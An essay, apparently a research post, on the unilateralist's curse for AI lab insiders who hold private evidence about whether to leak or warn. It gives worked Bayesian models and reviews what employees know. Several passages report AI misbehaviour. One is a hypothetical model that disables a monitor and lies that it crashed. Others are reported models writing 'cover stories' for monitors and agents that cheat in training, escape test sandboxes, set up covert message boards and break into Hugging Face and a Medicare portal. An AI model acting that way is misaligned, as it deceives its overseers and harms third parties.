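# Private information held by AI lab employees and the unilateralist's curse

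## The unilateralist's curse and its assumption of equal evidence

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for an act to happen too often when any one of many people can do it based on their own estimate of its value. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of the problem, in which people all want what is best for everyone but disagree about what that is. If many such people could each take a drastic step alone, the one who takes it has probably overestimated its value, so each of them should be slower to act than their own judgment suggests. That advice is harder to apply to employees of frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because they often know things that almost nobody else does.

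Suppose an engineer at an AI lab reads the test logs of an unreleased model. In the logs, the model disables a monitoring tool and then reports that the tool crashed. She takes this to her manager, who attributes it to a quirk of the test and keeps the launch date. Eleven colleagues have read the same logs, and none has taken the matter further. The engineer could send the logs to a journalist, and she believes that this would be good for the world on balance.

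Her leak would be a unilateral act, a step that one person can take without the agreement of others. A public warning or sabotage of the launch would also be one. The engineer is an insider, meaning a current employee of a frontier lab or a former one who judges by what they saw there. Outsiders are people without access to a lab's non-public information, however expert they may be. The logs are private evidence because they bear on whether to leak and only some of the people who might judge the leak have seen them.

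### The model

Bostrom and colleagues imagine N agents, any of whom could carry out some initiative alone. The initiative has a true value V*, which is positive if it would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V*, but each agent has an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the error, so that F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. If V* is negative, an agent makes the mistake of acting when her error is larger than −V*, which has probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The chance that all N agents hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

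P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

In the paper's worked example, V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single agent acts by mistake only if she overestimates by more than one standard deviation, which happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that somebody acts is 29.2% with two agents, 49.9% with four, and 87.4% with twelve, the number of people who have read the logs in the engineer's lab. Each person's judgment is equally good whatever the size of the group, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Among four agents, the largest error averages about one standard deviation, which is just enough to make an act worth −1 look neutral.

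Adding people helps very little with good initiatives. If V* is +1, the group fails to act only if all four agents badly underestimate it, and the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. But the group quite often carries out bad initiatives.

Auction theorists already knew a version of this problem. When an item is worth about the same to every bidder, each has a private, partial estimate of its value, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the winner tends to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. A rational bidder corrects for this by "bid shading", which means bidding what she would expect the item to be worth if she learned that her estimate was the highest. Bostrom and colleagues applied the same structure to people acting for the common good, where the "winner" is whoever goes ahead.

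Their historical cases include Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland, and many other people could have imported them. The case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is closer to the engineer's. In 1939 he noticed that uranium fission might lead to an explosion of unprecedented power. He decided to tell no one because he thought the discovery threatened mankind, and he correctly assumed that other scientists could notice it too. When war broke out he changed his mind and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the danger of a German bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his disclosure was a mistake.

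The same arithmetic applies in reverse when one person can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation, so the most pessimistic person decides whether it happens. For example, a single employee who judges a model launch harmful may be able to stop it through sabotage, however many colleagues think it worthwhile.

The curse is a bigger problem in some settings than in others. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, pointed out that existing institutions often catch the mistakes of over-optimistic individuals. A researcher who forwards a doubtful drug candidate, for example, can rely on later stages of testing to find side effects. Armstrong expected the curse to matter most for small risks of extreme harm, in badly regulated areas and with new technologies, and he gave future AI as an example of all three.

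### Correcting for it

An agent who knows about the curse can allow for it without talking to anyone. Her own choice makes a difference only if nobody else acts. If somebody else is going to leak the logs anyway, it hardly matters whether the engineer does. She should therefore ask what the leak would be worth in the situation where everyone else has looked at it and held back, which is also the situation in which her own estimate is the highest. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, wrote this as an application of Bayes' rule:

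P(V* | win) = P(win | V*) × P(V*) / P(win),

where "win" means being the agent with the highest estimate. The more agents there are, the more the condition "win" pulls the likely value of V* downwards.

Calculating a threshold for action requires a prior, which is a view of how valuable such initiatives tend to be before anyone evaluates this one. The paper uses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and estimation errors with the same standard deviation. A lone agent should then act on any estimate above 0. If all agents follow the same rule, the best threshold rises to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

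With four agents, the threshold for acting is an estimate of 1. An agent with that estimate, considering only her own evidence, would average it with the prior of zero, since both are equally informative, and expect the initiative to be worth 0.5. If she also supposes that the three others' estimates, which are as good as hers, all came out below 1, the expected value drops to zero and she has no reason to act. This drop of 0.5 is the discount, the amount by which a person should lower their estimate because others who could judge the act disagree or hold back.

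With this correction, four agents who apply the threshold of 1 carry out an initiative worth −1 only 8.8% of the time, compared with 49.9% for four who act on their raw estimates. But the correction also makes them miss an initiative worth +1 about 6% of the time.

The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows that the curse applies in full strength only to people who act naively on their own impressions. In its example, 15 scientists must each decide whether to publish a dangerous finding. Each has either a favourable or an unfavourable impression, which is right 75% of the time, and publication is as likely beforehand to be good as bad. If everyone with a favourable impression publishes, a harmful paper comes out almost 99% of the time. But a rational scientist who learned that all the others had stayed silent would conclude that her own impression was wrong. In the equilibrium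 that the post describes, a scientist with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time, and the chance of a harmful publication falls to about 43%. That is still high compared with a majority vote, which would bring it below 2%.

In the post, the scientist's reasoning depends on one step: "I'm only as sensible as they are." Someone who has seen logs that the others haven't would want a reason to accept that step.

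Bostrom and colleagues call their general advice the "principle of conformity". When any member of a group could act alone, each should become less likely to act, until the group as a whole acts no more often than it should. They describe three ways to follow this principle.

One remedy is to share data and reasoning before anyone decides. This works well where it is possible, but they note that disclosure may itself be the act in dispute. The engineer is in this position, as she cannot show the logs to outsiders without leaking them. Another is to adjust one's beliefs in the way the thresholds do, which takes a great deal of calculation and some idea of how many others are in the same position. The last is to keep one's own opinion but defer to the group in action, or "comply in action, defy in thought". A person might defer to the law, to an established institution, to a majority vote among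 those able to act or, if no vote is possible, to a guess at how such a vote would go. They concede that an imagined vote would seem to have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents on the American war in Vietnam. Even an arbitrary rule would help, such as letting only the tallest person able to act decide, because the number of people able to act would then no longer matter.

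The table gives the chance that a group of four goes ahead under each rule, with the same normal errors as before.

| Rule for the group of four | Act is harmful (V* = −1) | Act is beneficial (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone acts on a positive estimate | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| Anyone acts on an estimate above 1 | 8.8% | 93.8% |
| Only the tallest decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Three of the four must be in favour | 1.4% | 87.9% |
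| All four act on the average of their estimates | 2.3% | 97.7% |

Pooling the estimates does best overall. *Unilateralist*, a 2012 mailing-list post on the same model, reports that pooling does slightly better than a simple majority vote, and that voting roughly halves the losses compared with private thresholds.

### What the numbers assume

These figures depend on four assumptions. Armstrong (2012) spells out several of them in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, a technical addendum to the paper. His agents have identical preferences, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. Because the agents are interchangeable, he can prove that if they all adopt the best strategy they could share, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

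The assumption of shared goals makes V* a single number. If people want different things, an act can be good for one person's goals and bad for another's, so differing estimates of its value are not simply errors. A comment under *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many famous cases of defiance were disputes between people with different goals. An employee with shares in the lab might well have different goals from a colleague without them. Private evidence can still cause a problem, though, even if everyone at the lab wants the same outcome.

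The agents also start from a common prior, meaning that before seeing any evidence about a particular initiative, they would all give the same odds that an initiative of its kind is worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues call that assumption problematic. In a note to the 2013 version, they say that real agents are likely to have different priors, to have information that is not independent, and to be unsure how many others could act. They add that a model could include all this but would be far more complex.

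The model also assumes that all agents have equally good evidence. Each agent's error follows the same distribution F, so everyone's estimate is equally noisy. Epistemologists call such agents epistemic peers, meaning people with equally good evidence on a question and an equal ability to judge it. Because of this assumption, each person who holds back counts for as much as the person who wants to act. In the calculation for four agents, the three silent colleagues' estimates are each as reliable as her own, and together they outweigh it.

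An insider can reject this assumption. She can argue that the discount makes sense only when the people who disagree or hold back have seen what she has seen. Outsiders and many of her colleagues have not, so their doubts may show only that they lack her evidence. On this argument, she should discount her own estimate by less than the model recommends, perhaps by very little.

Bostrom and colleagues came close to this objection in the 2013 version of their paper, where they considered whether people who could not carry out an act should have a vote on it. Their example was a few HIV experts who know how to make the virus spread through the air. Outsiders cannot judge whether to publish this knowledge because they do not know what it is, and nobody can tell them without publishing it. They suggested that the experts might imagine how a majority would vote if it did know. This keeps the vote,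 but the experts have to guess how people who have never seen the evidence would judge it.

Some people outside the labs support the premise that insiders know more. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) that lab staff get information that reaches him later or never. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* forecasts a much wider gap, in which only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the newest systems can do.

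The remaining assumption is that people's errors are independent and average zero. Each person goes wrong for reasons that do not affect the others, and nobody is more prone to overestimate than to underestimate. If four people take their view from the same source, they share the same error, so a vote among them is no more reliable than one person's opinion, and the 1.4% in the table goes back up to 15.9%. Another commenter under *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* made much the same point with the example of a guru whose followers make up most of the population, so that a majority agreeing with the guru amounts to a single opinion.

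The thresholds do not correct for a bias in one direction, which does a different kind of damage from random error. Suppose that each of four agents overrates the initiative by one unit on average, on top of the usual random error. If they act on their raw estimates, they carry out an initiative worth −1 about 94% of the time. If they all apply the threshold of 1, they still do so 49.9% of the time, the same rate as four unbiased agents who make no correction. Bostrom and colleagues treat such a bias as a separate problem from the curse, since it would mislead even a person acting alone.

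The reply to the insider's objection is that insiders' errors are not independent and unbiased. People who join a lab, stay there and eventually consider drastic action are not a random sample of competent judges, and working in secrecy among like-minded colleagues shapes what they believe. Insiders may therefore share errors and be overconfident, and an insider who discounts her own judgment less because of what she has seen may be discounting it too little.

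## What employees of frontier AI labs know that outsiders do not

The insider's objection rests on the factual claim that people inside a lab have evidence about whether to act that outsiders lack. Thirteen current and former lab employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, made a version of this claim in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies possess "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how adequate their protective measures are and how large the various risks are. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They believed this made employees some of the few people who could hold the companies to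 account, but that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so.

The letter gives no example of such information and no estimate of how much exists, which is unsurprising since its signatories were objecting to confidentiality agreements. Enough private evidence has come out since then to show roughly what the information consists of. It concerns the abilities of unreleased models, safety training and the problems staff run into there, incidents, and how managers behave.

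Few employees know all of a lab's private information, and those not cleared for a project may know no more about it than outsiders do. OpenAI's policy of "information tenting" gives staff access only to projects they are specifically cleared for, according to a Financial Times report that The Decoder summarised in 2025. While OpenAI was developing o1, an early reasoning model, only cleared employees could discuss it in shared office spaces. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper, though Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that the company later refined the policy.

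### An estimate of 2.5 months

In May 2026, Shlegeris guessed that the gap between what he knew and what frontier lab employees knew was about 2.5 months. He meant that the private information that normally comes with a frontier lab job would be as useful to him for helping AI go well as learning immediately everything he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. The lab employees he had asked gave a similar median answer, but he had done no proper survey and was not very sure of the figure.

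The estimate applies to an unusually well-informed outsider. Shlegeris talks to lab researchers constantly and hears industry rumours, and people occasionally tell him what seem to be important commercial secrets. A legislator or a journalist on another beat knows much less, so they would learn more from the same job.

It also averages over everything a lab keeps private, whereas the engineer in the earlier example has one set of logs and one decision to make. A lab's secrets could provide ten weeks of foresight overall and still include a log that would change most people's minds about a launch.

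Shlegeris also thinks a technical employee has more than half of the private evidence that separates someone like him from the company's chief executive. Most insiders lack the rest too.

### Unreleased capabilities

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (training it to predict text) about seven months before releasing it. Shlegeris would have liked to know then that GPT-4 was more intelligent than people had reason to expect. OpenAI also kept o1 secret for about ten months. The project existed under the name Q* by November 2023, and OpenAI released the model in September 2024.

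He thinks such long leads have become rarer, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. Even when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, it published test results one month after deploying the model internally. Employees also don't always understand what they have. The success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who worked on it.

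Secrets about how companies design and train models matter even less, in his view. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed ones and reveal a good deal about training. He does list three technical secrets that would have helped outsiders think about safety:

- the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which were useful for predicting AI progress and which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before Google DeepMind published them;
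- the discovery that simply scaling up reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on multi-step tasks would not produce massive gains in ability;
- the use of reinforcement learning on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

All three are now fairly public, and he suspects that companies have fewer such secrets than they used to.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release the models safely. Some thought the problem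 could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

The article gives outsiders the employees' conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. Mills names none of her sources, publishes no test results, and does not identify the models that were hard to contain. "Far more powerful" could describe a lead of two months or of a year. Some of her sources on the debates work outside the two companies, so it is unclear how many have used the models themselves. It is also unclear what share of employees hold the views she reports. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly.

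Parts of the claim have better support. Mills points out that outsiders had already seen some of what unreleased models could do, since an Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an OpenAI model had helped to prove hundreds of other results. Two days before her article, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reported the company's internal measurements of log-perplexity. Companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over a text that the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a short piece of text) that came next. Lower values are better.

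GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that after OpenAI upgraded a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, it began to solve long-standing mathematical problems, and the answers arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. People reading that thread saw the jump in ability as it happened.

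Pachocki wrote that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects new ones between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Insiders' advantage is therefore mostly in seeing what existing models can do, and it helps them much less in predicting what the next model will do.

### Safety training and alignment problems

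Shlegeris considers safety training the most important area in which employees are better informed. They know far more than he does about how companies train current models to behave as intended, what goes wrong, how the companies respond, and how they prevent misuse. For example, he thinks outsiders know very little about character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Employees also know more about how companies combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. This could matter for judging whether a model might scheme, that is, pursue its own aims while appearing to cooperate.

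Most employees with this knowledge train the models or study their failures, and they disagree about how much it matters. Some employees told Shlegeris that inside information had moderately changed their views on the risk of misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend), while others said it had not changed their views much. Some colleagues who saw similar things hardly changed their minds, and an insider who claims that outsiders would agree with her if they saw what she has seen has to explain why.

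The later evidence is more alarming, though some of it is again anonymous. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" in their chain of thought to satisfy the people monitoring them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) described a related problem in a training run, where AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools in order to cheat. The training then reinforced this behaviour.

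OpenAI identified the trend in a retrospective review, after one of the resulting models had already caused a serious incident. The employees who ran the training had access to the records but had apparently not noticed the pattern. A lab can produce far more private evidence than its staff can read, so employees with access to it do not necessarily know what is in it.

Published safety tests can mislead outsiders as well as reach them late. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that labs' published evaluations may not have reflected how the companies use their models internally, sometimes with safeguards off. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running models without their usual safeguards in tests that led to break-ins. Chan has no inside access and was judging from those incidents.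 But if he is right, waiting 2.5 months would not give outsiders what insiders know, because the published results describe different conditions.

### Incidents

The best-documented incident happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation in which AI agents had to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents got out of their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the solutions. Two models took part, and the main one was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so outsiders had no way of knowing what it was like.

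OpenAI's later account shows who knew what. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on Artifactory, an internal server for software packages, and the agents went on to use the server as a message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June employees responding to an alert from a monitoring tool traced it to agents using the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

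On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board. Their team rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and on 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, in a statement it updated twice in July (OpenAI, 2026). Its role in the break-in therefore stayed private for only about a day after anyone there had established it, but the earlier warning signs stayed private for much longer. Days after the admission, executives at other AI companies were still asking for details, Fortune (2026) reported. The public first heard of the message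 board on 5 August, when two OpenAI employees spoke at the Black Hat security conference and, according to Forlini (2026), traced the origins of the breach to a test on 7 May. The late-May observation and the June alert became public only on 26 August. Both fell outside the week of 7 to 13 July that OpenAI had asked outside investigators to examine (Fortune, 2026).

A second case took longer to reach the public. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

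Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

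The public learned of the break-in 96 days after it happened, but OpenAI's staff seem to have been unaware of it for roughly the first eight weeks. Their private evidence dates from around 12 August, about four weeks before they told the agency and six weeks before the public knew. An OpenAI employee with no link to the review would probably have learned of the break-in from Albanese.

### How managers behave

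Insiders can also see how their managers respond to bad news. Shlegeris wants to know how people at the companies react to evidence of misalignment and whether they would decide well under pressure. He notes that this is hard for outsiders to judge, though not exactly secret, and that it may differ between companies. Employees throughout a company each see a small part of this evidence. The engineer knows that her manager attributed the logs to a quirk of the test, but she may not know whether he mentioned them to anyone above him.

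Until 2024, people who had received OpenAI's restrictive non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements knew something about the company's attitude to criticism that the public did not. According to Whistleblower Network News, the "Right to Warn" letter followed the revelation that the company had used these agreements.

Outsiders learned of the June 2026 decision to let the evaluation continue two months after it was made. After the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Casar and Pat Ryan asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported that Ryan said publicly in September that the company had refused to answer, after it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki as a private message board. Ryan's account does not establish what OpenAI's managers knew when he asked.

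Several of Mills's sources told her they feared the companies would put profit before safety, and that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to delays in pretraining a recent model. The sources' impressions are weaker evidence than a log of a model's behavior. Two people who read the same log can at least check what the model did, while an employee's sense that her executives are out of touch depends on which meetings she attended and how alarmed she already was.

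### Whether the gap is widening

The dated cases allow a rough comparison with the 2.5-month estimate. Times in the table run from when someone at the lab had the information, so they leave out the weeks before anyone did.

| Information | Who had it inside | Time until it was public |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's abilities | Staff with access to the model | About 7 months |
| o1's abilities | Staff cleared for the project | About 10 months |
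| Test results for Mythos | Anthropic staff using or testing it | About 1 month |
| The OpenAI agents' message board | One team, from late May 2026 | About 10 weeks |
| OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in | Staff investigating it | About 1 day |
| The break-in at the Medicare portal | Security team, by 12 August 2026 | About 6 weeks |

The four leads from 2026 are all shorter than 2.5 months, so the dated evidence does not contradict Shlegeris. But the table is biased towards short gaps because it can only include secrets that have come out, so it would omit anything OpenAI or Anthropic has kept private since the spring. The case for a much wider gap in late 2026 depends mainly on Mills's sources, who are numerous but anonymous and gave her no dates. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, wrote that people he knew at the labs began to change their attitudes in June because of what they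 saw in internal tests. This fits her account, but it is one person's impression of his acquaintances.

Shlegeris expected the gap to shrink in the short term but warned that it could then grow. He worries about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research and each advance makes the next one faster. A company that pulled well ahead would be under less pressure to release its best models and might keep them for its own research. Companies might also sell finished products that reveal little about the underlying models, and less gossip might reach outsiders. Two months would bring far more progress than they do now, and the public might get a say only after companies had made irreversible decisions.

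Shlegeris imagined a company that was secretive because it was comfortably ahead. Mills's sources describe companies that are considering keeping their best models internal because they cannot make them safe enough to release. In either case, employees would work every day with systems that outsiders could not try.

Some developments narrow the gap between what employees and outsiders know. California's SB 53 requires companies to report to the state's emergency services office every three months on risks from models they use internally. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures gave outsiders a measure of progress they had never had. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. But the SB 53 reports and the perplexity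 figures both depend on what a company chooses or is obliged to report, and neither would show an outsider the engineer's logs.

### What inside access does not provide

An insider's private evidence is mostly about her own employer. Shlegeris writes that employees have to wait for news of other labs much as outsiders do, although some companies track rumours about their rivals well and he often hears gossip about one lab from friends at another. Insiders also misjudge what their rivals know. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought. DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, was much better than most people expected, apparently including staff at American labs. After Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, comparable figures from other labs were still unavailable, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI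 reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

An OpenAI employee who learned in early July that agents were escaping their test environments might have concluded that her company was unusually careless. But in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The case for a leak intended to slow down one reckless company may be weaker if its competitors have the same problem.

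The value of a unilateral act, V* in the unilateralist's curse model, depends both on the facts inside the lab and on how the lab, its rivals, governments and the public would respond. The engineer's logs are evidence of what the AI model did, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether a newspaper story would delay the launch, help a competitor or lead to new rules. Insiders have misjudged the public before, as they did with ChatGPT.

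Some outsiders know more than anyone at a lab about how governments react. When OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the Medicare portal, the agency at first marked the incident as low impact. Officials then worried that OpenAI might publish before the government was ready, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to announce anything without the agency's consent. Those discussions were also private evidence, held by Australian government employees.

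## Why better evidence weakens the case for discounting

The objection to discounting the engineer's judgment starts from what her logs show about the model. It has four steps:

1. The discount that the unilateralist's curse model recommends assumes that everybody's evidence is equally good.
2. Insiders have evidence that the people who disagree with them, or hold back, have not seen.
3. When people have not seen a piece of evidence, their disagreement has no bearing on what that evidence shows.
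4. An insider should therefore lower her estimate by less than the model recommends, and perhaps hardly at all.

### How far the premises hold

The model assumes equal evidence, but only the size of the discount depends on that assumption. Suppose the engineer estimates that an act is worth 2, and four other people each tell her they estimate −1. With the same prior as in the earlier model, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average of the five estimates and the prior, which counts as an estimate of 0 with a weight of 1. Each person's estimate has a weight of 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of its error.

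If all five estimates have a σ of 1, the average is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33, and the engineer should not act. If the four others' errors are typically twice as large as hers, each of their estimates gets a quarter of the weight of hers, the average rises to 0.33 and the act looks worthwhile. If their errors are four times as large, the average is 0.78, close to the 1.0 she would reach without hearing from anyone. The discount shrinks as the others' evidence gets worse, but it disappears only if that evidence contains no information.

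Insiders have extra evidence about facts inside the lab, but little about the consequences of acting. The engineer's σ is therefore small for the facts and about as large as an outsider's for the consequences, so no single weight describes how much better informed she is.

The strength of the objection also depends on who disagrees with her. Only people with access to the logs can leak them, so the restraint that counts against a leak comes from colleagues who could have read the same logs. The objection does not help her much against them. It is a better defence of a public warning that outsiders doubt, because they could have issued one too and many of them have never seen a log.

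Daniel Ellsberg's case has the same structure. Bostrom and colleagues note that most of his peers with clearance to read the Pentagon Papers presumably did not believe that leaking them would serve the common good. Those peers had access to the same evidence, so he could not attribute their restraint to ignorance of the documents. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that an imagined vote might have come out differently if it had included outsiders. Many outsiders might have wanted the papers published, so including less informed people does not always strengthen the case for restraint.

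Uninformed disagreement has no bearing on private evidence if that evidence leaves no public trace. But if outsiders could read a system's published test results, and those results reflected what the logs contain, their lack of alarm would be weak evidence about the logs too. Even when outsiders' disagreement has no bearing on the logs, they may have sound views on what a leak would do.

### An act with two unknowns

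To separate these two parts in an example, let the value of an act be V = A + B, where A is the value of the consequences of acting and B is what the facts inside the lab add. For a leak, A is higher if governments and rival labs would respond sensibly, and B is higher if the model is dangerous. A and B are independent, and each has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each person sees A plus an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only people with access see B, and they see it exactly.

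An employee reads A as 1 and sees that B is 2. Her reading of A is as informative as the prior, so she averages the two and expects A to be 0.5. Her first estimate of V is therefore 2.5.

Four other people now consider the act, each going by their own estimate, and all four oppose it. Suppose none of them has seen B. Each expects B to be 0 and so opposes the act if their own reading of A is below 0. If the true value of A is a, the chance that one person's reading is below 0 is Φ(−a), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The chance that all four readings are below 0 is Φ(−a)^4.

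The employee's beliefs about A after her own reading follow a normal curve with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5, which is proportional to e^(−(a − 0.5)²). She multiplies this curve by the chance that all four would be against, and takes the mean of the result:

E[A] = ∫ a · e^(−(a − 0.5)²) · Φ(−a)^4 da / ∫ e^(−(a − 0.5)²) · Φ(−a)^4 da ≈ −0.543.

Her estimate of V falls from 2.5 to 1.46, and the act still looks good.

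Now suppose that all four have seen that B is 2. Each one's estimate of V is 2 plus half their reading of A, so they oppose the act only if they read A as below −4. Φ(−4 − a) takes the place of Φ(−a):

E[A] = ∫ a · e^(−(a − 0.5)²) · Φ(−4 − a)^4 da / ∫ e^(−(a − 0.5)²) · Φ(−4 − a)^4 da ≈ −2.836.

Her estimate of V is now −0.84, so she should not act. Her evidence and the number of opponents are unchanged, but these opponents disagree with her despite knowing B, so their readings of A must be very unfavorable.

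| Who is against the act | Her estimate of A | Her estimate of V |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody she knows of | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Four people who have not seen B | −0.54 | 1.46 |
| One person who has seen B | −1.10 | 0.90 |
| Two people who have seen B | −1.94 | 0.06 |
| Four people who have seen B | −2.84 | −0.84 |

One informed opponent lowers her estimate of the act's value about as much as eleven or twelve uninformed ones. Two informed opponents cancel almost all of the act's apparent value, which would otherwise take about 80 uninformed opponents, or more if some of them shared the same error.

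Private evidence justifies discounting outsiders' disagreement only on the part of a judgment that the evidence bears on. The four uninformed opponents leave the employee's estimate of B at 2, as the objection claims they should. But they lower her estimate of A by 1.04, exactly as much as they would if she had no private evidence. Their disagreement therefore raises the value that B must exceed to justify the act from −0.5 to 0.54, and the act is still justified only because her estimate of B is large. An employee who had seen something mildly worrying, worth 0.3 on this scale, should change her mind when four outsiders disagree.

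### Changing the assumptions

The drop to −0.84 depends on informed colleagues opposing the act, which would almost never happen under the example's own assumptions. Given what the employee knows, the chance that one informed colleague would oppose it is about 1 in 8,400, and the chance that four would is about two in a billion. If she did find four informed colleagues against her, she ought to doubt the assumptions before concluding that A is about −2.8, since her colleagues might interpret the logs differently or want different things.

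In practice, people with access to B would interpret it with some error. Suppose each of them reads B with an independent error of standard deviation 1, just as they read A, and the employee's reading of B is 2. She now expects B to be 1, and her first estimate of V is 1.5. Four uninformed opponents lower it to 0.46, and four informed opponents lower it to −0.38. The chance of meeting four informed opponents is now about 1.6%, versus about 6% for four uninformed ones. The act still looks good after uninformed opposition and bad after informed opposition, so that result does not depend on anyone seeing B perfectly. But the margin in favor of acting is much thinner, and fewer uninformed opponents would be enough to remove it.

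In both versions, the four others act on their own estimates without allowing for the curse. If they were already cautious, their holding back would be weaker evidence. Suppose none of them has seen B and each acts only if they read A as above 1. In the version where the employee sees B exactly, their holding back lowers her estimate of A only to −0.09 and leaves her estimate of V at 1.91. The discount on A is 0.59 instead of 1.04. The discount would disappear only if the others had never weighed the consequences, or would have held back whatever they concluded.

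Adding A and B together assumes that bad enough facts can make up for a bad public response, which favours the insider. In some situations the facts may instead determine how much is at stake, while the response determines whether the act helps or harms. For example, if a leak about a dangerous model would lead its maker to hand the project to a less careful team, the leak does more harm the more dangerous the model is.

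The value would then be closer to A multiplied by B. With B equal to 2, the employee's first estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Suppose four uninformed people, who expect B to be positive, oppose the act because they read A as below 0. Her estimate of A then falls to about −0.54, and her estimate of the value to about −1.09. Her private evidence no longer protects her, since it has no effect on whether V is positive. It only means that a mistake about A would do more harm.

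### Auctions with one informed bidder

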